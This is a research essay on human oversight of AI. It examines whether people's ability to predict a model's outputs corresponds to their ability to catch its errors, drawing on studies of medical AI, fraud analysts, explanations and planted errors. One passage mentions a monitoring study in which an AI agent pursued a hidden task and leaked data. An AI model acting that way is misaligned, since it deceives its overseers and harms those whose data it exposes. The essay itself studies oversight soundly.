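People can catch a model's errors without examining its work. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. This seemed to show that people can supervise a model by questioning it, even when it knows more than they do.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggest a simpler explanation for the questions about factual knowledge. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Across 399 conversations, people who ended up with the right answer sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who ended up with the wrong one sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. This fits the strategy but doesn't prove people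 used it, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations.

A made-up example shows why the strategy works only for a while. Someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions and would guess on the other 60, so alone she would score about 70%. With a model, she answers the 40 herself and accepts the model's answers to the other 60.

| | Current model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
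| Model right on the 40 questions she knows | 30 | 40 |
| Model right on the other 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Model's score alone | 70% | 90% |
| Her score with the model | 80% | 90% |
| Model's errors she corrects | 10 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

With the current model's help, she scores higher than either she or the model does alone, and she catches a third of its errors with no false alarms. Her gain over the model comes entirely from questions that she can answer and it can't. Once the model can answer every question she can, she adds nothing to its score, although her score with its help is higher than before.

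If researchers take her 80% as evidence that she could oversee stronger models, their oversight task has poor construct validity, because it measures her knowledge of the subject rather than her ability to judge answers she couldn't have produced. If a bank's officers know more about lending than its model does, the same result would be good evidence that they can oversee it, because catching errors by knowing the right answer is a valid form of oversight as long as the overseer knows that answer.

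Subject knowledge is a particular problem for testing premise 5 because it can raise both simulation scores and error-catching rates. An experienced loan officer could outscore a novice on both measures even if neither had learned anything about the model, and the resulting correlation would look like support for the premise.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

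GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without a list of suggested research questions and 73% with it, so they would have done slightly better by accepting every answer, even though they would then have caught no errors. After their research, they were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Many took a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

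Overall accuracy also reveals little in a smaller experiment by the same team. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, reports that showing people arguments for both answers gave no overall advantage but improved accuracy when the model was wrong.

### An AI that became less reliable

Overseers also have to notice when a system that used to work well starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this with 48 participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

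Participants listened to 40 heart recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

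Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked about changes. Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, participants who did so were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the others. Their initial answers stayed about as accurate as before, so their accuracy fell because they changed correct answers after seeing the AI's.

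Accuracy could have fallen without participants becoming worse at catching errors. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so their 58.3% accuracy there was also their error-catching rate. Someone who caught 58.3% of errors and wrongly rejected 16% of correct recommendations throughout the experiment would have scored 81.4% in the first block and 58.3% in the last, almost exactly what the researchers observed. The results are therefore consistent with participants treating the AI the same way throughout, which also fits how few of them noticed it failing.

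Researchers can't calculate sensitivity for the last block, because it contained no correct recommendations and participants therefore couldn't raise a false alarm. A participant who had learned to reject everything would have scored 100%. The first block had the opposite problem, because it gave each participant only one error to catch.

Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible standards for successful oversight. A person with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants failed to beat the AI in the first block but beat it in the other three. In those three blocks, they did worse than people without help, so their oversight met the first standard but not the second.

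Beating the AI is too easy a standard when the AI is bad. In the last block, one correct answer out of ten was enough to beat it. Comparing people's performance with and without the AI is a better test of whether it does harm, but this standard is too lenient when the AI is usually more accurate than they are. A physician could override many of the AI's correct diagnoses and still do better than she would alone.

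### Rare errors and unequal costs

Errors were much more common in these studies than they should be in a system that a hospital or bank has decided to use. The suspicious officer catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of correct decisions. When 20% of decisions are wrong, 60% of her rejections are justified. If only 1% were wrong, then in 10,000 decisions she would catch 60 of the 100 errors and reject 990 correct decisions. Only about 6% of her rejections would be justified, and her manager might well tell her to reject fewer decisions.

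Overall accuracy becomes almost useless in this situation. An officer who accepts everything gets 99% right, while the suspicious officer gets only 89.7%.

Rare errors may also be harder to notice. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the human review of AI output, cites evidence that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and argues that checking an AI can therefore take more work as the AI improves. If people do miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, an experiment in which a third of the outputs are wrong will overestimate the share they catch at work. But using a realistic error rate makes measurement very slow. Estimating one person's error-catching rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 errors, so if 1% of outputs are wrong, that person would have to review about 10,000 outputs.

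People's attention declines during long reviews, which further complicates measurement. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) recommends studying this decline with signal detection measures. An officer who catches fewer errors at the end of the day may have become worse at recognizing them, or may just be more reluctant to reject a decision.

How suspicious an overseer should be depends on what her mistakes cost. The suspicious officer catches seven more errors than the trusting one and raises seven more false alarms, so she is the better overseer whenever a missed error costs more than a false alarm. More generally, an overseer who wants to keep the total cost down should reject an output if the probability that it is wrong exceeds

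cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed error).

If a missed error costs $5,000 and a false alarm costs $200 in extra work, an overseer should reject any decision that has more than about a 4% chance of being wrong. But an overseer who only wants to be accurate should reject a decision only if it is more likely wrong than right. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice, a tendency to accept an AI's advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. Rewarding overseers for accuracy would therefore encourage them to accept more of a good AI's outputs, including some of its most costly errors.

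The number of outputs matters too. Langer and colleagues define effective oversight as reliably reducing the risks of using an AI system, and risk depends on how many harmful outputs get through. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications after applicants start using AI. Even if better screening halves its error rate, it will approve 50% more harmful applications than before.

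### Planted errors and errors nobody can verify

Researchers can get enough errors by planting them. Schlicker and colleagues, for example, edited the AI's recommendations to produce the error rates they wanted. They note that real malfunctions may be subtler or intermittent.

The share of planted errors that people catch depends on how large the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors with a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three, and 55% when it was off by four. A researcher could therefore report a higher catch rate for the same experts by planting larger errors.

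*EduPanel* also measured how often experts changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's. Experts revised 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. This revision rate would be a poor measure of oversight, because an expert who had already rated a video correctly should notice the AI's error and leave her own rating alone.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones because people and models tend to struggle with the same items. Suppose a model judges 90% of loan applications correctly, and a loan officer relying on her own judgement is correct on 95% of the applications the model gets right but only 65% of those it gets wrong. She will catch 65% of the model's natural errors. If researchers instead use the true outcomes to plant wrong decisions on randomly chosen applications, she will catch about 92% of the planted errors (.9 × .95 + .1 × .65),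 because most will be on applications she finds easy. Planted errors could be harder to catch than natural ones if the planted errors are plausible and the natural ones are absurd.

With natural errors, somebody has to determine which outputs are wrong. A bank can't do this for applicants it rejected, because it never sees whether they would have repaid. Shi and colleagues used natural errors and included only datasets whose reference answers they judged to be at least 90% accurate, but they still found doubtful cases. On one item, people with AI help seemed to have followed the model in wrongly calling an agent's behaviour suspicious. The team then read the record and found that the agent had leaked data. The reference answer had apparently recorded whether the agent's hidden task succeeded, not whether its behaviour was suspicious.

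Imperfect reference answers distort results more as models improve. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the reference answers are 90% accurate, and their errors are independent of the model's. If the model is right 65% of the time, about 17% of its apparent errors are correct outputs. If it is right 95% of the time, the share rises to 68%. A perfect overseer would then seem to catch only 32% of the model's errors, because she would rightly accept the 68% that are correct.

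## Whether simulation scores predict decisions made with AI

A direct test of premise 5 must measure both how well people predict an AI's behavior and how well they catch its errors when given the same kind of explanation. Few studies have done both. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin et al., 2020) is the best-known attempt.

### The same plates of food in two tasks

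Buçinca and colleagues simulated an AI that judged from photographs whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate. The AI was wrong on 6 of 24 plates. For half the plates, participants saw an example-based explanation, which consisted of four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar. For the other half, they saw a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognized. Either kind of explanation could expose a mistake. In one case, the example photographs showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

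In the prediction task, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 people judged each plate without knowing its fat content. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw only its answers, and 18 had no AI.

| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: AI's answers predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
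| Prediction task: same, when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Decision task: people right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: people right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share who trusted this AI more, prediction task | 58% | 42% |
| Share who trusted this AI more, decision task | 35% | 65% |
| Share who preferred this AI, prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Share who preferred this AI, decision task | 37% | 63% |

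People caught 15 percentage points more of the AI's errors when it gave examples than when it listed ingredients (p = .01), but the prediction task did not show this difference. Their opinions were even less useful. They trusted and preferred the AI with examples in the prediction task, but favoured the AI with ingredient lists in the decision task, even though they missed more of its errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

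### How much a tie can prove

The experiment shows that two explanation methods with equal simulation scores can differ in how well they support oversight. It doesn't establish that prediction and oversight are unrelated. Nobody did both tasks, so the data can't show whether people who predict the AI better also catch more of its errors. Nor can the data give a correlation across explanation methods, because there were only two and their simulation scores were equal.

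The tie is fairly precise. With 183 people answering 12 questions for each kind of explanation, the difference has a margin of error of about 3 points from chance alone. The 15-point gap in the decision task has a wider margin, roughly 11 points, because each participant saw only three errors with each kind of explanation.

However, this was a weak simulation test. Participants knew the true fat content, so anyone who assumed that the AI was always right would have scored 75%, 11 points above the average. If the wrong explanations went with the AI's wrong answers, people predicted about 72% of its right answers and 40% of its errors. Balancing the number of right and wrong answers wouldn't have separated the two kinds of explanation, because people scored about the same with each kind on both. But no group made predictions without an explanation, so it's unclear whether either kind helped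 people predict the AI. A more sensitive test of what people had learned might have favoured the examples.

### Attention to the explanation and to the case

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people pay more attention to the explanation when they predict the AI's answer than when they judge a plate of food. Predicting the answer requires thinking about the AI, whereas people judging the food can just accept what the AI says. Participants in the prediction task rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding than the examples. On this account, participants in the decision task avoided the effort of checking the lists and accepted the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. However, the difference in rated effort was small (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale), and the researchers did not measure attention.

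A small follow-up study fits their account. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay attention. If 37% of people preferred examples, as in the online decision task, eight or more out of eleven would do so only about 2% of the time. But most of these participants were graduate students whom the researchers met in person, which could also explain the difference. They also seemed to accept the AI's errors more often with examples, the opposite of the online result.

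*To Trust or to Think* (2021), a later experiment on food choices, offers further support. Participants who trusted the AI more did worse on items it got wrong. Those who found the system more mentally demanding were better at identifying the source of carbohydrates in the meal. These are only correlations, but we would expect them if catching errors takes effort that people can choose not to make.

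Attention to the AI is not enough, however, according to experiments with 3,800 people by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights and others didn't, but the model's outputs were the same in every condition. In the first experiment, 1,250 people predicted the model's output for each apartment, saw the actual output, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Everyone therefore did both tasks and had to think about the model before deciding.

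People predicted the two-feature model with visible weights most accurately. But they did not follow it more closely than the other versions on ordinary apartments, where following it would have made them more accurate. The model greatly overpriced two unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and people who could see the weights corrected these mistakes less than people who couldn't. The presentation with the best simulation scores was therefore not the best for oversight, even though the procedure had forced people to attend to the model.

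Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues blame information overload. When they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. People who could see the weights also did better in an experiment where they estimated each price before seeing the model. Studying the model had probably distracted people from the apartment. Similarly, a loan officer who is working out how much each repayment counts may not notice that a 25-year-old applicant claims 20 years in the same job. Making people decide first does not reliably help, since it did not help the physicians who listened to heart recordings with a failing AI.

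This is stronger evidence against premise 5 than the food experiment, at least for ranking explanations, because the simulation scores did differ. But it comes from only four ways of presenting one model and two unusual apartments, which were always shown last.

### Fraud analysts

Few people judge plates of food or apartment prices for a living, but Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, studied three professional fraud analysts who reviewed past purchases from a large online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves purchases with a low risk of fraud and declines those with a high risk. Analysts review most of the purchases in between, which they can approve, decline or pass to a senior colleague.

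The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each of seven conditions, about 15% of them fraudulent. Three conditions used common attribution methods: LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees) and TreeInterpreter. Two others used fake explanations that listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, with a missed fraud costing more than a wrongly declined purchase of the same value.

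| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 | 48.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 49.3% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 38.4% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 40.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 38.7% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 38.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 29.9% |

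The risk score made the analysts faster. None of the three explanation methods significantly improved their decisions compared with the score alone, and taken together the methods slowed them down. The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones. The analysts still felt sure of their decisions more often with LIME (36% of the time) than with the score alone (24%).

The study is realistic but small. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference in the share caught between two conditions has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The apparent drop with explanations could be due to chance, and the study could also have missed a useful improvement. The analysts completed the stages in a fixed order (data, then score, then explanations), so practice may have affected the comparisons.

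Nobody tested how well the analysts could predict the risk score. LIME raised prediction accuracy by 11 points in Hase and Bansal's experiment on census data, but the people, data and model were all different, so the contrast is suggestive at most. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that people at work rarely have to predict a model's output, so being able to predict it is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help them.

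An earlier study with the same retailer and analysts reached a more favourable conclusion about explanations, but half of the purchases in it were fraudulent, and the researchers counted all mistakes equally. A study of real experts can therefore also mislead if its mix of cases and scoring differ from those of the job.

### Help that does not explain the model

Editors of scientific journals often choose a paper's reviewers from a list that a model has ranked by similarity. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied how to help them, using a simpler task. In the study, 271 online workers matched a summary to one of three news articles, each with a similarity score from a language model. On the hard questions, the three articles covered the same topic and differed only in details, and the highest-scoring article was correct just a third of the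 time.

Workers who saw only the similarity scores chose the right article on 46.6% of the hard questions. Those who also saw SHAP highlights, which marked the words that had raised or lowered the score, were right on 35.2%. Another group saw highlights on the sentences most similar in meaning to the summary's, and were right on 58.6%. For a story about a volcano in Chile, the sentence highlights brought out the rising rivers, the one detail that set the right article apart, but the SHAP highlights did not. Most people in each group that saw highlights thought they were helpful.

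The best group must have corrected at least 38% of the model's mistakes, even if it answered correctly every time the model was right. The group's highlights came from comparing the texts and did not explain the model's score. This is good evidence that people can catch more of a model's errors without learning anything about the model. Chen and Talwalkar, who worked on both this study and the fraud study, conclude that researchers should design help for particular tasks instead of relying on general-purpose explanations.

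### Persuasive explanations and checkable ones

An explanation can also make errors harder to catch by persuading people that a wrong output is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict, and different groups of raters saw different parts of this work. The study focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker was unsure and its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

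Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided raters when the AI fact-checker's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Those who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the verdict was right (about 86%) but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. They could have predicted the AI's output perfectly because the verdict was on screen. In a simulation test that left the explanation visible, one of the displays that caused the most over-reliance would therefore have scored highest.

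In a later round, when the raters had more practice, plain evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the display with reasoning, verdict and confidence level made them less accurate overall.

This research can also overstate the danger. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first claimed in *The Persuasion Paradox* that fluent explanations from language models increase people's confidence and reliance without reliably improving their accuracy. In one experiment, people solved visual puzzles with an AI that was wrong on four out of ten. Each group had 20 people, giving 80 attempts at the puzzles the AI got wrong. People who read its explanations answered correctly in 13 of those attempts (16.2%), compared with 30 (37.5%) for those who saw the probability it assigned to each option.

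The first version of the paper called the differences between groups in correcting the AI's errors significant, but the test figures it gave were the same as those for overall accuracy. The revised version has a more cautious title and reports that these differences are not significant (p = .055). On verbal reasoning questions from a law-school admission test, people who read explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answers. The revised paper concludes that no single kind of help was consistently best.

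The results may have differed because readers can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but have to translate the argument into shapes to check it against a visual puzzle. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the model and the quality of its explanations, so Cohen and colleagues can't say which difference mattered.

Mazes provide a clearer case of an explanation that makes checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022), an AI offered answers to mazes and sometimes highlighted its path. The highlighting made no difference on easy and medium mazes, but people were more accurate with it on hard ones, where following a path should take much less effort than finding one. The analysis was exploratory, but the result fits the idea that people check an AI's answer when an explanation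 makes checking easy enough.

### Prediction as a minimum requirement

Supporters of simulation tests can accept all this evidence and still defend prediction as a minimum requirement, with a low score ruling an explanation out. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), which reports an experiment with 1,000 people, treats prediction tasks as a lower bound on interpretability. If people can't work out a model's output, or how a small change to the input would affect it, then researchers shouldn't call the model interpretable. Baer and colleagues also regard prediction as a minimum requirement, but they grant that success at it may not carry over to decisions made with an AI.

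Simulation scores are a plausible measure of understanding, since someone who can't anticipate anything a model does hardly understands it. They are a less plausible measure of oversight, because an explanation can expose an error without teaching people to predict the model. Suppose a loan applicant earns 4,500, repays 1,000 and has missed no payments. The bank's model would give her a score of 2.5 and approve the loan, but a clerk types her income as 450, so the model gives her −1.55 and rejects her. An attribution chart shows that a very low income caused the rejection. The loan officer, who has the applicant's payslip, sees the mistake at once, but the chart has not made the officer any better at predicting the model's next decision.

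The officer can now predict what the model would do with the correct income, which is counterfactual simulation. This suggests that counterfactual tests are less likely than forward tests to reject a useful explanation, but they could still reject the highlighted paths in the mazes. A highlighted path lets someone check whether the AI's answer is right, but it gives them little idea of what the AI will answer for the next maze, or for the same maze with one wall moved.

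Buçinca and colleagues' results also count against the defence. People caught more errors with examples than with ingredients, even though they predicted the AI equally well with both. The examples probably exposed mistakes, as with the churros. People without an AI were right about only 46% of the plates, while people with examples were right about 63% of the plates that the AI got wrong. The researchers had assigned the errors to plates at random, so they had not deliberately put them on easier plates. Still, both kinds of explanation may have improved prediction equally, so the study doesn't prove that an explanation can help with oversight without helping with prediction.

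Explanations can also help people by conveying the AI's uncertainty. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues point out that people need to know when an AI is likely to be wrong, and argue that a simulation test can't measure how well an explanation communicates this. If the bank's officer sees that the model is only 55% sure of a decision, she knows to check it, even if she couldn't have predicted it.

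Explanations therefore need to help people predict the model only when oversight depends on anticipating what it will do. If researchers used simulation scores to choose which explanations to test in more expensive studies of decisions made with AI, they could discard some that work well for checking one output at a time. We don't know how often this would happen, because researchers rarely run decision studies on explanations that fail simulation tests.

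### Measuring the value of an explanation by decisions

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes judging explanations by how much they improve decisions, whether or not they help people predict the model. The researcher first specifies the possible actions, the unknown facts that determine whether an action turns out well, and the payoff for each combination of action and facts. The paper then defines three values, which a simplified version of the bank example can illustrate.

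Suppose the bank gains $800 when a customer repays a loan and loses $3,200 when one doesn't. Overall, 80% of applicants would repay, so approving everyone earns nothing on average (.8 × 800 − .2 × 3,200), the same as rejecting everyone. But the applicants' files divide them into two equally large groups, a safer one in which 95% would repay and a riskier one in which 65% would. The average loan earns $600 in the safer group and loses $600 in the riskier group. The best policy is to approve only the safer group, which earns $300 per application, averaged over all applications.

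Officers who see the files and the model's outputs without explanations approve 90% of the safer group and 20% of the riskier group, which earns $210 per application. With explanations, they approve 95% and 15%, which earns $240.

| Value | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | Best decisions with the files, against the best decisions without them | $300 |
| Human-complementary value | Best decisions with the files, against the best use of the officers' decisions alone | $90 |
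| Behavioural value | Officers with explanations, against officers without them | $30 |

The explanations therefore gave the officers a third of the improvement still available to them. If the human-complementary value had been only $5, a study that found no benefit would have been weak evidence against the explanations, because there was almost nothing to gain. Researchers can calculate the theoretic value before they test anyone, and the human-complementary value once they know how people decide without explanations. Simulation scores do not indicate how much an explanation could improve decisions.

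Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation calculated only from the case's data and the model's output, because it adds no information to them. By the same reasoning, someone who made perfect use of the data would not need the model's output either. But real people don't use data perfectly, and in the food experiment the AI's answers raised average accuracy from 46% to 72%. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman suggests that an explanation may help people by letting them compare the model's use of a case with their own understanding of it. The officer with the payslip did this when she noticed the mistyped income.

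This approach fits oversight better than simulation does when researchers know the right answers and how serious each kind of mistake is. But the ideal decision-maker knows how often each kind of case turns out well or badly, and researchers have to estimate those rates from past data. A failure that has never occurred in those data can't affect the estimates, so an explanation that would help an officer foresee it could appear to have no value.

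## Study designs that would predict oversight success

In the apartment experiments, people predicted a model's output and priced the apartment in the same session, while in the food experiment different people did the two tasks. Neither design can show whether a loan officer who predicts her bank's model well today will catch more of its errors next month, on a kind of applicant she has never studied. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people twice, some weeks apart.

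### A validation study at the bank

The study could have six steps:

1. Before the officers see the model, they judge which of 60 past borrowers repaid their loans, which tests their knowledge of lending. They also take a standard reasoning test.
2. They study some of the model's decisions with explanations. Everyone gets the same kind of explanation, so that differences in scores come from the people.
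3. They take a simulation test with the explanations off the screen. The model is wrong on half of the items, and the officers also give their own answer to each one.
4. They spend four weeks away from the model. Everyone goes on to the next step, whatever their simulation score.
5. They review 120 of the model's decisions about students, a group none of them studied, and flag the ones they think are wrong. The researchers know that 30 are wrong, and score each officer on both errors caught and false alarms.
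6. The researchers predict these oversight scores from the knowledge and reasoning tests. They then add the simulation score and see how much the prediction improves. They publish this plan before they collect any data.

The bank could find out which decisions are wrong by lending to a random sample of students regardless of the model's output and waiting to see who repays. Otherwise the researchers would have to plant errors.

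The improvement in step 6 is the simulation score's incremental validity, or what it adds to the prediction beyond the other tests. If simulation scores correlate with oversight success only because both depend on knowing about loans, the bank could drop the simulation test and test its officers' knowledge of loans instead.

Subject knowledge is a serious alternative predictor of oversight success, judging by the coding-agent experiment of Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants who rated themselves advanced Python programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. The correlation between proficiency and success was .34, though with only 36 participants the true value could be anywhere from about zero to .6. Participants with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest.

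### How many people it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

n = 3 + (2.80/z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

For a true correlation of .30, z is .3095 and n is 85. But if the reliability is .7 for the simulation test and .6 for the oversight measure, random error lowers the observed correlation to .30 × √(.7 × .6), or about .19, and n rises to 206.

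A reliability of .6 is a reasonable guess for step 5. With 30 errors to catch, luck typically moves an officer's error-catching rate by about 9 percentage points. If the officers' true rates have a standard deviation of 11 points, the reliability is just under .6. Measuring how well people oversee a coding agent takes longer. Participants' results on the two silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were weakly related, which suggests that a researcher would need about 12 defects per person to reach .6. Participants spent an average of 6 minutes on each defect they missed and 11 on each one they resolved.

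Testing incremental validity takes many more people because the correlation to be detected is smaller. Suppose oversight has observed correlations of .19 with the simulation score, .25 with lending knowledge and .20 with reasoning. Suppose also that the simulation score correlates .30 with knowledge and .25 with reasoning, which correlate .30 with each other. Knowledge and reasoning together then explain 8.0% of the variation in oversight, and adding the simulation score raises this to 8.9%. Among people with equal knowledge and reasoning scores, the correlation between simulation and oversight is only .10.

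People also drop out between sessions. Draheim, Sibley and colleagues (2025), in *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment*, lost 183 of 461 US Navy volunteers in one week, mostly to scheduling problems. The last column of the table allows for a similar loss of 40%.

| What the study has to detect | Correlation | People needed | Recruits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link between simulation and oversight, measured without error | .30 | 85 | 142 |
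| The same link, with reliabilities of .7 and .6 | .19 | 206 | 344 |
| What the simulation score adds to the other two tests | .10 | 736 | 1,227 |

A study of 736 people would have a margin of error of about .07, so a result near zero would also be informative because it would rule out a contribution of .10.

A positive result could still be false if the knowledge test is unreliable. Suppose the simulation score predicts oversight only because of lending knowledge, which correlates .6 with the simulation score and .5 with oversight. The simulation score then correlates .30 with oversight, and controlling for knowledge with a perfect test would reduce this correlation to zero. With a test whose reliability is .6, a correlation of about .15 remains, because people with equal test scores still differ in what they know. Researchers who tested about 360 people would have an 80% chance of mistaking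 this remaining correlation for incremental validity. They therefore need a long knowledge test, or two versions of it, to estimate and correct for its error.

### Tests that predicted later performance

A correlation of .20 to .30 is about what military pilot selection achieves after a century of improving its tests. Draheim and colleagues studied two tasks from the US Navy's selection tests. In both, a person keeps a crosshair on a moving aircraft, using a throttle in one task and a stick in the other. They compared 133 flight students' scores with their later grades in an introductory flying course. Across six attempts, throttle scores correlated .21 to .32 with the grades, and stick scores only .06 to .10.

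On the official test, which the students had taken about two years before the study, the stick task predicted scores better (.22 against .15). Draheim and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. With 133 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about .17, so chance could account for much of the reversal, and a bank that tested 133 officers could easily pick the wrong test. The paper cites simulations in which a reasonable sample for correlations is about 250 people.

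The Navy had already used the official scores to choose these students, so they differed less from one another than applicants do. This restriction of range lowers correlations. Correcting for it raised the throttle task's correlation on the first attempt from .24 to .35. The bank would lower its own correlations in the same way if it let only the participants who predicted best oversee the model, so step 4 keeps everyone in the study.

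Another Navy subtest, on spatial direction, predicted performance in flight training when it was developed. Within three years of its introduction in 2013 it no longer did, because candidates had shared tricks online for solving it. Most candidates now get no more than one question wrong. Loan officers whose jobs depended on a simulation test would have the same incentive to share tricks. Draheim and colleagues also report that selection tests in the Second World War predicted performance in early training well, but predicted performance in advanced training and combat relatively poorly. A simulation test might similarly predict performance in a short review exercise better than in a year of real oversight.

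Medical licensing exams can be checked against a more distant and more important criterion, patient deaths. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked the US licensing exam scores of 1,744 doctors to the records of 150,907 patients hospitalized in Pennsylvania with one of five conditions, such as pneumonia or stroke. After adjustment for the patient's age, other illnesses and further factors, each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with 6% lower odds that a patient died in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). At the average death rate of 2.7%, that is between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

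Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the risk of death, and differences between hospitals for 12%, so even a perfect test of doctors could not have predicted much of it. The same may be true of oversight if an officer's success depends mostly on her workload or on how the screen presents the cases. No one assigned patients to doctors at random, so some doctors may have had sicker patients than the records show. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* uses a different criterion and links low scores on postgraduate exams to later sanctions against doctors.

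The closest precedent is research on situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what is going on and what will happen next. Pilots and control-room operators need it to supervise automated systems. In SAGAT, the best-known test of situation awareness, researchers freeze a simulated task without warning and ask the operator about the system's current state and where it is heading. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of such tests, reports that SAGAT detected the expected difference between two conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended.

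People with better situation awareness perform only slightly better. Bakdash and co-authors combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of .26 between awareness and performance, with a plausible range for individual results from −.15 to .60. They warn that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. A more recent meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the link as moderate. Scores on simulation tests could likewise respond reliably to a new explanation method but predict little about how well people will oversee the model.

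This field also shows how small studies can overestimate correlations. An earlier synthesis by Endsley, a leading theorist of situation awareness, reported an average correlation of .46. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that Endsley averaged only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they used all 241 results from 38 of the same papers, the average was .29. The median study had 24 participants, which gives a 41% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. With so few participants, a correlation must reach about .34 to be significant even in a one-sided test, so any significant result would overestimate a true correlation of .29. If researchers validate simulation tests in groups of 24 and publish only the successes, they will overestimate correlations in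 the same way.

### Ranking explanation methods

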